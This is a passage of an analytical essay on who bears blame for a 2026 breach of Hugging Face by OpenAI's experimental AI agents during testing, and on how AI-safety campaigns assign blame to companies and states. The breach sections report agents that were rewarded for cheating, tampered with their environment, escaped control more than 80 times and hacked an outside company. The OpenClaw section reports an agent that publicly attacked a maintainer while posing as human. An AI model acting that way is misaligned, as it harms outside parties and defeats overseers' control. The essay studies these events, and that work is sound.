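OpenAI had good reason to know this in general, since it says it has studied cheating by AI systems for a decade. It also later found in its records that training had sometimes rewarded the experimental model for cheating or for tampering with its surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. Its staff apparently did not know this in July. They would have been more likely to know if OpenAI had monitored the models' written reasoning during research as closely as it did when the models wrote code for staff. The company says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be a little optimistic, since OpenAI improved its methods after learning what to look for, but the company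 is still admitting that a practical alternative existed.

Finally, OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know about the message board, or see its importance, when they dealt with the compromised server in early July. Yet responders had found a message board on 27 June. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company, since one group had a crucial fact and another made the decision. Thompson would say that the leaders are not excused if they should have expected such facts to get lost. OpenAI seems to accept something like this in its plan for preventing another breach, where it promises to specify which teams must hear about such behaviour and who has the authority to pause a test.

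On this evidence OpenAI looks more careless than indifferent, but two reports could make its position worse. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* mentions press reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training methods could lead to such an incident. Stephanie Nguyen and colleagues say that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, which they find telling. How far the firings count against OpenAI depends largely on when the researchers spoke up and to whom. A warning to a senior manager in June would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk, while criticism in August would only be evidence of how the company treats its critics.

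Nearly everything the public knows about the breach comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside researchers to whom OpenAI gave access. Those researchers explained how the agents had behaved, but stated that their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. It also did not cover the decision of 7 July.

### When the burglar is not an employee

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, the company would have been liable, according to Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes him and two other law professors on why an AI agent is different. American law generally makes employers pay for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of their work, even if the managers were blameless, but only if an employee has committed a wrong. A human burglar intends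 to break in, but Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah doubts that courts are ready to find a state of mind in anything that is not human. If a court finds that the agent committed no wrong because it had no intent, the company is not liable under this rule.

Anyone accusing the company therefore has to find fault with what its people did. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thinks a criminal case would probably fail because the company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Many American criminal codes define recklessness more broadly, as consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk. The restart on 7 July looks worse by that standard, but prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that particular people had recognised the risk to outsiders, whereas staff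 had just repaired a compromise of OpenAI's own server.

A civil negligence case would be easier. The burden of proof is lower, and the question would be whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm. Tokson says some people would go further and make companies strictly liable, so that they would pay for the damage whenever an agent broke out, however careful they had been. This would suit an unforeseeable harm, but it would also remove the need to blame anyone.

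Calo adds that OpenAI may benefit from being first, because no court has dealt with such a case. The next company will find it harder to claim surprise. Anthropic, a rival, disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three websites during tests. So the OpenAI breach probably changed what the industry can be expected to know, and an identical breach in 2027 would be more blameworthy.

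As the victim, Hugging Face was the obvious party to bring a civil case, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that it would not take legal action for the time being. He did want some way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks.

### The official inquiries

State officials moved first. In August, City & State PA (2026) reported that Pennsylvania's attorney general had joined a coalition of 15 states demanding more transparency from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, published by his office, described the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released", but OpenAI says it was for internal use only. The difference matters because people are used to blaming companies for faulty products, and this model was never a product. IAPS notes that no federal rule requires companies to report on models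 they use internally, or on incidents involving them. Stephanie Nguyen and colleagues report that attorneys general in Alabama, Montana, Florida and California have opened their own inquiries.

Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reported that members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, was already calling the leadership's decisions "reckless" and citing warnings that AI could threaten human existence. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate questions from senators of both parties. Hawley was using "reckless" as a moral criticism, which he did not have to prove in court. He was also using a small harm with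 a known culprit to draw attention to a much larger danger.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is also investigating, but not only because of the breach. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency's inquiry covered several AI companies, and Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

California went furthest: its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the state's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke unfair competition law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it affects a whole community or a considerable number of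 people. The state says the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

Neither claim requires a court to decide what an AI agent intended, because both concern what people did. Bonta accuses OpenAI of running dangerous tests without enough protection and of making false promises about them. The nuisance claim resembles the philosophers' argument that exposing others to a serious risk can be wrong even before it hurts them, since Bonta can bring it without waiting for a power cut or a hospital failure.

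Bonta also attacked the word "rogue". In a statement reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismissed "science fiction fantasies" about the attack and called it the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed above safety. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) nevertheless opens by saying that the company's agents "went rogue". In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos describes much the same pressure as a dilemma that competition creates for every company, whereas Bonta treated speed as OpenAI's choice and blamed the company for it.

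Bonta also cites OpenAI's nearly decade-long record of talking about the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks as a reason to think that it understood the danger. The state's complaint includes OpenAI's disclosure to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

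OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Anthropic's disclosure supports the factual part of this reply. The reply is a weak defence, because similar conduct by other companies wouldn't excuse OpenAI's, but it is a better complaint about fairness, since pursuing only known incidents discourages disclosure. However, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. According to Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*, he says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and blog posts. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

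The fines may matter less than the rest of the case. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it names. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both, the total would be only $400,000, though it could count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. No court had ruled on these claims when the state filed the suit.

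### An agent with no visible owner

In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) writes, "The agents belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue." Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, is more worried about agents that belong to nobody, such as one that has copied itself to a rented server and pays the bills from its own account. Lopez concedes that nobody has documented such an agent.

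A milder version has already happened. OpenClaw is open-source software that people use to run their own AI agents. One of these agents proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It had accounts on several websites under an identity that could pass for human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it.

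In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use this case to illustrate what they call constitutive unaccountability. They think that some arrangements of people, machines and institutions contain nobody who could answer for the harm, and that nothing will help unless the arrangement itself changes. Most scholars instead treat the obstacles to holding people accountable for AI as things that better rules or more openness could remove. From 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, Nguyen and his colleagues listed 20 conditions that produce constitutive unaccountability. For example, responsibility spreads along a supply chain, nobody can trace an outcome to its cause, and no one can sue or punish a machine. They found 17 of the 20 in the OpenClaw case.

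The long supply chain included the people who wrote the software, the companies whose models it used, the developers of its add-ons, the websites where the agent had accounts and whoever had started it. The software's licence disclaimed liability. Even the agent's human disguise may not have been planned, because OpenClaw's standard instructions encourage agents to develop a personality.

The disguise also affected whom people sided with. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side, mainly in discussions that linked to the agent's blog rather than to his account. This is one man's estimate, but it suggests that people may side with a machine if they hear its version first and have no human to connect it with.

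A score of 17 out of 20 should not be taken as a measurement, because Long Hoang Nguyen and colleagues chose OpenClaw as a compelling example and relied on three public sources. Several of their conditions also applied to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents could not be sued or punished either, they worked too fast for people to follow, and responsibility for them was spread among several teams, but California still had someone to accuse. The condition that mattered most in the OpenClaw case was that nobody could find the operator, and even that was temporary. If the law had required every agent to carry a traceable owner's name, the maintainer would have known whom to complain about on the first day, although most of the other conditions would have remained. The framework allows for this, since such a law would change the arrangement itself.

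### Seven hundred agents and one owner

More parties contributed to the breach than the public argument suggests. A software company had supplied a product with unknown flaws. Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses, and some of its users had left their passwords where anyone could find them. The test's creators had included tasks that may have been impossible. The attack might not have happened without some of these contributions, but the official inquiries concentrated on OpenAI, as did most British respondents to YouGov's poll. People were evidently willing to ignore the other contributors when one company had trained the models, designed the test conditions, received the alarms and decided to carry on.

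Among the agents, though, responsibility was as diffuse as in any account of interacting systems. Hundreds of them contributed and none was clearly decisive. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability, working alone, probably could not have done some of what they achieved together. This did not protect OpenAI from blame, because all the agents were OpenAI's.

Suppose instead that the 700 agents had belonged to 200 customers of five AI companies, and had met on a public website. Each customer could show that its agents had sent only a few messages, and each company could say that its agents would never have managed the attack without the others. Nobody would have had the power to stop all the agents, so there would have been no equivalent of the restart on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues worked from more than a thousand transcripts that one company gave them, whereas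 investigators in this case would need records from five rivals, each with a reason to blame the other four. The damage to Hugging Face could be the same. The breach is good evidence that people will blame a company for what its agents did without orders, but campaigners cannot infer from it whether people would blame any of these five companies.

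## Naming companies and states in AI campaigns

California could sue OpenAI because the breach had already happened and the agents had one owner. Most AI campaigners are trying to prevent a catastrophe that several companies and governments might cause together. They have to decide whom to accuse, and in 2025 and 2026 different campaigners made quite different choices. Meanwhile, the people they might have accused began to agree with much of what the campaigners said.

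### Whom the campaigners accuse

PauseAI, a group founded in 2023 to call for a pause in training the most capable models, mostly treats the danger as something governments ought to stop. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that at the group's London march in February 2026, its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd outside Google DeepMind's office that their many different concerns led to one conclusion, to slow down. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The same article quotes a man at a second march in November who called the AI race "insane" and said that nobody would win it. PauseAI marches past particular companies' offices, but its supporters put much of the blame on the race.

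Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses individuals. When Joe Carlsmith, a well-known writer on AI risk, announced he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that the technology such companies were building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called him a sellout. In February 2026 she and the journalist Robert Wright discussed her "call-out campaign" on the podcast NonZero (2026), including whether one Anthropic employee was a bad person. The podcaster Liron Shapira, who shares her fears about AI, challenged some of her criticisms in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* and asked whether she was losing allies for little benefit.

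Stop AI, a smaller group that blockades company entrances, blames both companies and the government. In its proposal, it accuses "the AI tech companies in San Francisco" of building something they admit could kill everyone, and calls the US government "tyrannical" for refusing to protect people from AI. It wants governments to destroy every model as capable as GPT-4 and permanently ban new ones. It would first limit training to 10²⁵ calculations per model and eventually lower the limit to 10¹². An ordinary laptop can do 10¹² calculations in a few seconds, so the group seems to have confused a total number of calculations with a speed. Taken literally, the lower limit would implicate almost anyone who has trained a neural network, including many students.

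Stop the AI Race, led by the activist Michael Trazzi, answers the replacement excuse directly by asking every chief executive to promise publicly to pause if every other major laboratory does the same. SFist's *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday* (2026) quotes the organisers' argument that some executives have nearly said this already. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told an audience at Davos in January that he was open to a conditional pause. An executive who blames the race for his company's speed should find this promise easy to make, since it binds him only if his rivals stop too. If he refuses, campaigners can blame him personally for refusing. SFist objects that the Chinese companies would never agree, which would make the pause unlikely but would not stop an American executive from making the promise. At a later march in San Francisco, described in Hindustan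 Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, Trazzi led chants aimed at Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic while calling for an international halt that would include China.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares condemn the building of advanced AI, whoever does it, in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do name companies, and The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, reports their claim that OpenAI and other major companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything. But they think it makes little difference which company succeeds. *Resources for Chapter 13*, an online supplement to the book, calls for a long global ban on developing advanced AI. In a podcast, Soares told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that the United States, China and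 other countries should stop it together (Bateman and Soares 2025). This resembles the approach of the landmine campaigners, who condemned the weapon and let its owners join them. It also suits Yudkowsky and Soares because they have some responsibility of their own. Their book admits that their institute introduced DeepMind's founders to the company's first major investor, an introduction the two now regard with ambivalence or regret.

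ControlAI, a campaign group based in Britain, accuses hardly anyone. It lobbies legislators, and in December 2025 the Guardian reported that more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Because it needs votes from several parties, it has good reason to ask politicians for a law without first asking them to condemn an industry their government is courting. ControlAI and PauseAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside American trade unions and Christian organisations.

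In the autumn of 2026, larger American groups with long experience of campaigning against corporations joined the AI campaigns. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for a protest on 20 October, set "the people" against "big tech CEOs". Partners in the protest included a nurses' union and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Protesters rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters that day, but they wanted Congress to act, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

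| Campaign | Whom it mainly accuses | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI | The race, more than any one company | Governments to impose a pause, executives to support it |
| Holly Elmore of PauseAI US | People who work for AI companies or excuse those who do | A pause, and an end to cooperation with the companies |
| Stop AI | San Francisco companies, and the US government for not stopping them | A permanent ban |
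| Stop the AI Race | Chief executives who will not commit themselves | A conditional promise to pause, then an international halt |
| ControlAI | Hardly anyone | Binding rules for the most powerful systems |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Anyone who tries to build superhuman AI | A long global ban |
| Freeze AI Now | Big technology companies' chief executives | A freeze, with rules from Congress |

Most of these campaigns blame companies or executives and ask governments for the remedy. In a YouGov poll after the breach, most Britons likewise blamed the developer and wanted stricter regulation.

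### Whether to stigmatise the people who build it

Geoffrey Miller's *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people* makes the most direct case for blaming individuals. Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that people direct moral anger at other people, not at the outcome of a game-theory problem or at "Moloch", a nickname in AI circles for runaway competition. If campaigners say that an industry is risking everyone's children but speak politely of those who work in it, he thinks listeners will conclude that the danger cannot be real. He wants campaigners to call AI leaders, engineers and investors evil, ostracise them, and later welcome back anyone who leaves and tells the public what goes on inside. He thinks many campaigners hold back because these people are their friends and housemates.

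Miller's argument about sincerity is good, since someone who says that a neighbour is about to poison the reservoir and then invites him to dinner will not be believed. It also fits Keck and Sikkink's advice about identifiable people. But his historical examples support him less well than he thinks. Besides the campaign against slavery, he cites those against vivisection, land mines, and chemical and biological weapons, and most of these succeeded by making a practice or a weapon shameful, as with land mines, whose designers few people could name.

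Several people who replied to Miller wanted the same distinction. One was willing to call the work or a company's goal evil, but not the person, because someone called evil has less reason to listen and finds it harder to change his mind gradually. Another pointed out that a person who wrongly ostracises somebody owes him a good deal afterwards. A third thought extreme stigma works only once most people already agree. Meat-eaters feel ashamed where nearly everyone is vegetarian, but where few people are, militant vegans mostly damage their own reputation. Miller answered that, according to polls, most people are already worried about AI and need to learn that they are the majority. That may be true, but people can worry about a technology without thinking its engineers wicked.

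An OpenAI researcher who works on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) also replied, saying that he took the danger seriously and had joined the company for that reason. He doubted that the tactic would work on people like him, and he found the discussion's references to Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised deportations to the death camps, abhorrent. One angry reply doesn't show how well the tactic works, and people can be expected to dislike a campaign that accuses them. But he was the kind of person who Miller hoped would one day blow the whistle.

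Stigma may also change who stays at a company. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, of whom 30 worry about catastrophe and argue for more testing. If stigma drives out half of the worried engineers and a tenth of the others, 78 remain, and the share who worry falls from 30 to about 19 per cent. The company would probably work more slowly and less carefully. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the worried engineers were achieving. Miller thinks such engineers achieve nothing, and that well-paid "AI safety" jobs mainly improve a company's image. Campaigners who disagree with him about this will probably also disagree with him about stigma.

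A more serious danger of blaming individuals is violence against them. After an attack on Altman's home on 10 April 2026, prosecutors accused a 20-year-old man of throwing a Molotov cocktail and then threatening to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. A few days earlier, somebody had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre. Altman called for a calmer debate, and Platformer asked who had inflamed it.

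Some commentators called the suspect in the Altman case a PauseAI activist. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said that he had posted 34 messages in its public chat over about two years, had received one warning from its moderators, and had never attended an event. It condemned the attack without qualification and said that frightened people become more dangerous without a peaceful movement to restrain them. Stop AI had a harder time answering questions about links to violence. Fortune (2026) reported that one of its founders had disappeared after allegedly assaulting a colleague, in a dispute in which he is said to have suggested giving up non-violence. The group says that it had removed him and that its present leaders are committed to non-violence.

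Nobody has shown that harsh language caused either of the attacks in April. But campaigners who believe that a few named people may kill everyone should expect some listeners to consider violence, so they have more reason than most to condemn it clearly in advance. They can aim their criticism at decisions, such as a release or a cut in testing, and name whoever made them. This keeps most of what Keck and Sikkink recommend, because someone is responsible for a decision and it can be reversed.

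### When the accused agree with the warning

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories began by saying that AI could create a much better future and that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures, said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, and called it the most important open letter in years (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). When Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later, it had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist.

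The signatories accused nobody and asked only for the means to have a slowdown, not for the slowdown itself. That may explain how so many employees of rival companies could sign, including senior executives whom a more pointed letter would have criticised.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a problem from game theory in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. Each AI company would gain by continuing while its rivals slowed and lose by slowing alone, so they all continue. Altman, shaken by the Hugging Face breach, said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. The comparison fits, except that executives can talk to one another and the prisoners cannot.

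In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he did not want to halt training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI and that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators.

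Amodei also wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the breach as one company's failure, since similar though less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He thought every frontier company should act as if the breach had happened to it. This is sound advice to companies, and more generous than a rival might have offered, but it also turns a case with a known culprit back into a problem that everyone shares. Some newspapers lost sight of the culprit altogether. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the breach as something that went wrong in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, when Hugging Face was the victim. The phrase "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", which Amodei and others use, makes this mistake easy.

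An executive who publicly warns about the dangers of AI is hard to accuse. If a campaigner denounces Amodei for endangering the public, he has already described the danger, perhaps more vividly than she would. Her audience may see him as an ally and wonder why she is attacking the company that seems most worried. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, recorded on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger rejected the idea that such warnings are a publicity stunt. He said that these concerns are decades older than the companies, and that the executives are desperate for something to defuse a race they do not think anyone can stop.

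Other campaigners accept the warnings but distrust the executives who give them. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) appeared two days after Amodei's essay. The digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, said that people should believe the billionaires about the danger but not trust them to regulate themselves, and should hold companies accountable for harm they had already caused. This position does not depend on whether the executives are sincere. It also lets campaigners use the warnings as evidence of what the companies knew, as California's attorney general did with OpenAI's. Of the four tests for a perpetrator, knowledge is usually the hardest to prove, and the companies' own warnings go a long way towards proving it.

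### What campaigners can still hold against them

Critics can judge an executive by a standard he has endorsed. Keck and Sikkink observed that activists gain leverage over a government by exposing the gap between its promises and its practice. By the same logic, a company that has warned of danger and made promises about it should be more vulnerable to such pressure than one that has stayed silent.

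The clearest gap concerns Anthropic's promise to pause. Stop the AI Race complains that the company "quietly dropped" it in February 2026. The word "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published its new policy and reporters wrote about it, but the change is important. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise had applied regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic had written the replacement excuse into its policy seven months before its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. A defender could say the two positions are consistent, because the chief executive thinks restraint works only when companies exercise it together. Anyone who had relied on the earlier promise would still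 have a fair complaint.

The promise about evaluators is newer and the evidence is thinner. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with them. Mowshowitz welcomed this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators the full access of an employee, because each has trade secrets to protect. This reason is understandable, but the companies knew about their trade secrets when they made the promise. A campaigner could ask for a public list of what the evaluators may not see.

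Amodei's second essay also supports his critics' case. He writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and rejects the idea that building it carries a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, someone would be at fault for a catastrophe, and developers would have a poor excuse in pointing to diffuse causes. He accepts part of this conclusion. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies should be responsible for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not protect them from lawsuits.

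So Amodei accepts blame for building AI badly, while many campaigners blame him for building it at all. His defence on the second charge is that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by setting an example, which he calls a "race to the top". He tells people who turn down other companies to explain which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. But he admits that being ahead accelerates the field, which is one of the things campaigners blame him for. He claims that risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic. Nobody can check this directly, and it depends on how rivals would have behaved, as the example of five companies showed. Mowshowitz thinks the safety gains do not make up for the acceleration, because he considers even the best current safety practices inadequate.

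Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The promise would mean more if he described the evidence that would persuade him. He also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Stop the AI Race puts nearly the same question to all the chief executives, and it is a good one because it separates the race from the other reasons for continuing. Campaigners could ask Amodei to work for such an agreement if he says yes, and he could no longer give China as his main reason for continuing if he says no.

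Accusing executives of bad motives is a weaker tactic than criticizing their conduct, because conduct is much easier to prove. Outlook India notes that Anthropic had confidentially submitted draft documents for a possible stock-market flotation around the time of the first essay, and some readers took the essay for marketing. The essay may have helped to sell the company, but an executive can have shares to sell and still be sincere.

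### When shaming a government works

Campaigners who want a ban or a treaty must influence governments. Political scientists have studied what happens when outsiders publicly condemn a government, but their research concerns human rights, where the accused government is breaking an existing norm. No comparable norm exists against racing to build AI, so a government accused of racing can deny doing anything wrong.

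Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) compared 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. She measured how often Amnesty International, United Nations bodies and the Western press condemned each government, and how that government then behaved. Condemned governments often improved political rights, for instance by holding elections, but killing, torture and other political terror usually continued and sometimes increased. She suggests that some leaders did not control their own police, while others made visible reforms such as elections and then used violence to avoid losing power. Cause and effect are hard to separate in such data, because governments that are already becoming more violent also attract more criticism. In a 2012 study of genocides and mass political killings, however, Matthew Krain found that international condemnation tended to reduce their severity.

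AI companies and states under pressure could respond as the governments in Hafner-Burton's study may have. A government could satisfy its critics by publishing safety reports while moving its most dangerous work into a secret military project. A campaign that measured its success by counting the reports would wrongly conclude that it was succeeding.

Rochelle Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) argues that governments readily criticise their rivals but seldom their friends, although criticism works best between friends. A friend's disapproval threatens a relationship that the accused government values, while a rival's does it little harm, and its leaders can win support at home by defying the foreigner. Much of the evidence comes from the Universal Periodic Review, in which members of the United Nations examine one another's human rights records. Its first two rounds, from 2008 to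 2016, produced more than 50,000 recommendations. In an earlier analysis of the review, Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments were gentler with their strategic partners, but that those partners' recommendations were more likely to be accepted. A government may still ignore a recommendation after accepting it.

Jamie Gruffydd-Jones has found something similar among Chinese citizens. American criticism of China's human rights could make them think better of their government's record, particularly when they could see it as a rival's attack on their country. An American campaign to shame Beijing could backfire in the same way.

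### The United States and China

Reactions to Amodei's first essay were much as Terman would predict. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump vowed at the end of September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Alberto attributes to Xi Jinping the remark that the proposal came from a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

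The Chinese complaint is self-serving, but it has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to keep the United States and its allies ahead, and that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Whatever the merits of that policy, a Chinese official sees a rival asking everyone to be careful while he stays ahead.

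Each government can therefore use the other as its excuse. Washington says that it must not lose to Beijing, and Beijing says that Washington's concern for safety is a disguise. Neither has to deny that the technology is dangerous. States have a better claim than companies to this replacement excuse in one respect, because no legislature can bind both the United States and China. But the excuse is weaker in another respect, because neither state has to refuse rules for its own companies' tests because of the race, and the failures that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face gave America no advantage over China.

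An American group that criticises the American government avoids being seen as a hostile foreigner, and Stop AI plans to start in the United States and turn to China and Russia later. Chinese citizens have much less freedom to campaign, so pressure on Beijing would have to come mainly from governments it wants as friends, such as Brazil or Pakistan. Pressure on Washington would have to come mainly from allies such as Britain and Japan. If Terman is right, these governments will be the most reluctant to speak out.

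The United States and China have cooperated on AI without either having to admit fault. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about the technology, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. Reuters reported that the Americans called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel will not stop a race, but it creates a small duty to report incidents, and a government that hides one can be blamed for breaking it.

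### What the International Court of Justice said about shared harm

A government that cannot be shamed might still be legally responsible. On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on states' duties over climate change, a problem with many more contributors than AI has. The judges unanimously rejected some large emitters' argument that nobody could assign responsibility for a harm to which every country contributes.

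Emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself unlawful, they said, but a state breaks the law if it fails to take proper care to protect the climate from significant harm. That care includes regulating private companies, so a government can be responsible for what it allowed an oil company to do, even though the company's emissions are not the government's own act. How much care a state owes depends partly on its wealth and abilities, and scientific uncertainty does not excuse doing nothing.

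The court then addressed the fact that many states contribute to climate change. Under the ordinary rules of state responsibility, an injured country may bring a claim against one wrongdoer without suing the others. The judges thought it was scientifically possible to work out each state's share of total emissions, past and present. To win compensation, an injured country would also have to show that climate change had contributed to a particular event, such as a flood, and how far the resulting damage could be traced to the accused state. The judges accepted that this link is looser than in a case of local pollution, but said it is not impossible to prove.

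Several of these ideas would suit AI. If a company's system caused a disaster abroad, its government could be at fault for having failed to regulate the company, and could not excuse itself by pointing out that other governments had been equally lax. Because the wrong lies in the lack of care, campaigners could identify it before any disaster, for example when a government learns that an AI system has repeatedly escaped during tests and does nothing. A minister accused of refusing to require tests also could not shift the blame for that refusal to the AI.

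But the judges were interpreting climate treaties and a customary duty to protect the environment, and it is uncertain how far that duty covers a cyberattack or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. They could also rely on decades of agreed science and on a common unit of harm, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Nobody can measure a country's share of the danger from an AI race. This would matter little if one company's system caused the disaster, because its home state would be clear, but it would matter a lot if systems from several countries had interacted. The opinion is also not binding, and neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction over disputes. Campaigners would mainly use it to answer officials who say that when everyone contributes, nobody is responsible.

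### When the named culprit is a substitute

A campaign that needs a culprit may settle for a convenient one. OpenAI is the obvious candidate because it is famous and was caught. In the example of five companies that each had a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, closing one left about four-fifths of the risk, even if its rivals did not speed up. The public might still feel that somebody had dealt with the problem. Campaigners can reduce this danger by accusing a company of breaking a rule that they would apply to all its rivals. "OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding an intruder" implies such a rule, unlike "OpenAI is evil".

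Campaigners can march past the offices of some developers, but not all. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so that anyone can download and alter them. Several of the strongest such models come from China. If a stranger removes the safeguards from a downloaded model and causes a disaster, the developer can truthfully say that it had no control over him, and it cannot recall the copies. But the developer chose to publish the weights, and that decision would make quite a good subject for an accusation because it was deliberate and has a date. Few campaigns concentrate on it, though Stop AI does demand a ban on releasing large models openly. The industry's split over open release does not match its split over the pace of development. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a letter in July defending open weights, but that it also says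 it has never advocated banning them. A campaign that judged companies only by whether they supported slowing down would miss the issue of open release.

Blaming a country carries a different risk because it could increase the danger it is supposed to reduce. American campaigners who call China the reckless party give their own government a reason to hurry, and the Global Times can do the same for Beijing by calling American safety proposals a plot. These accusations also help executives, because a company that presents itself as the nation's champion is harder to restrain.

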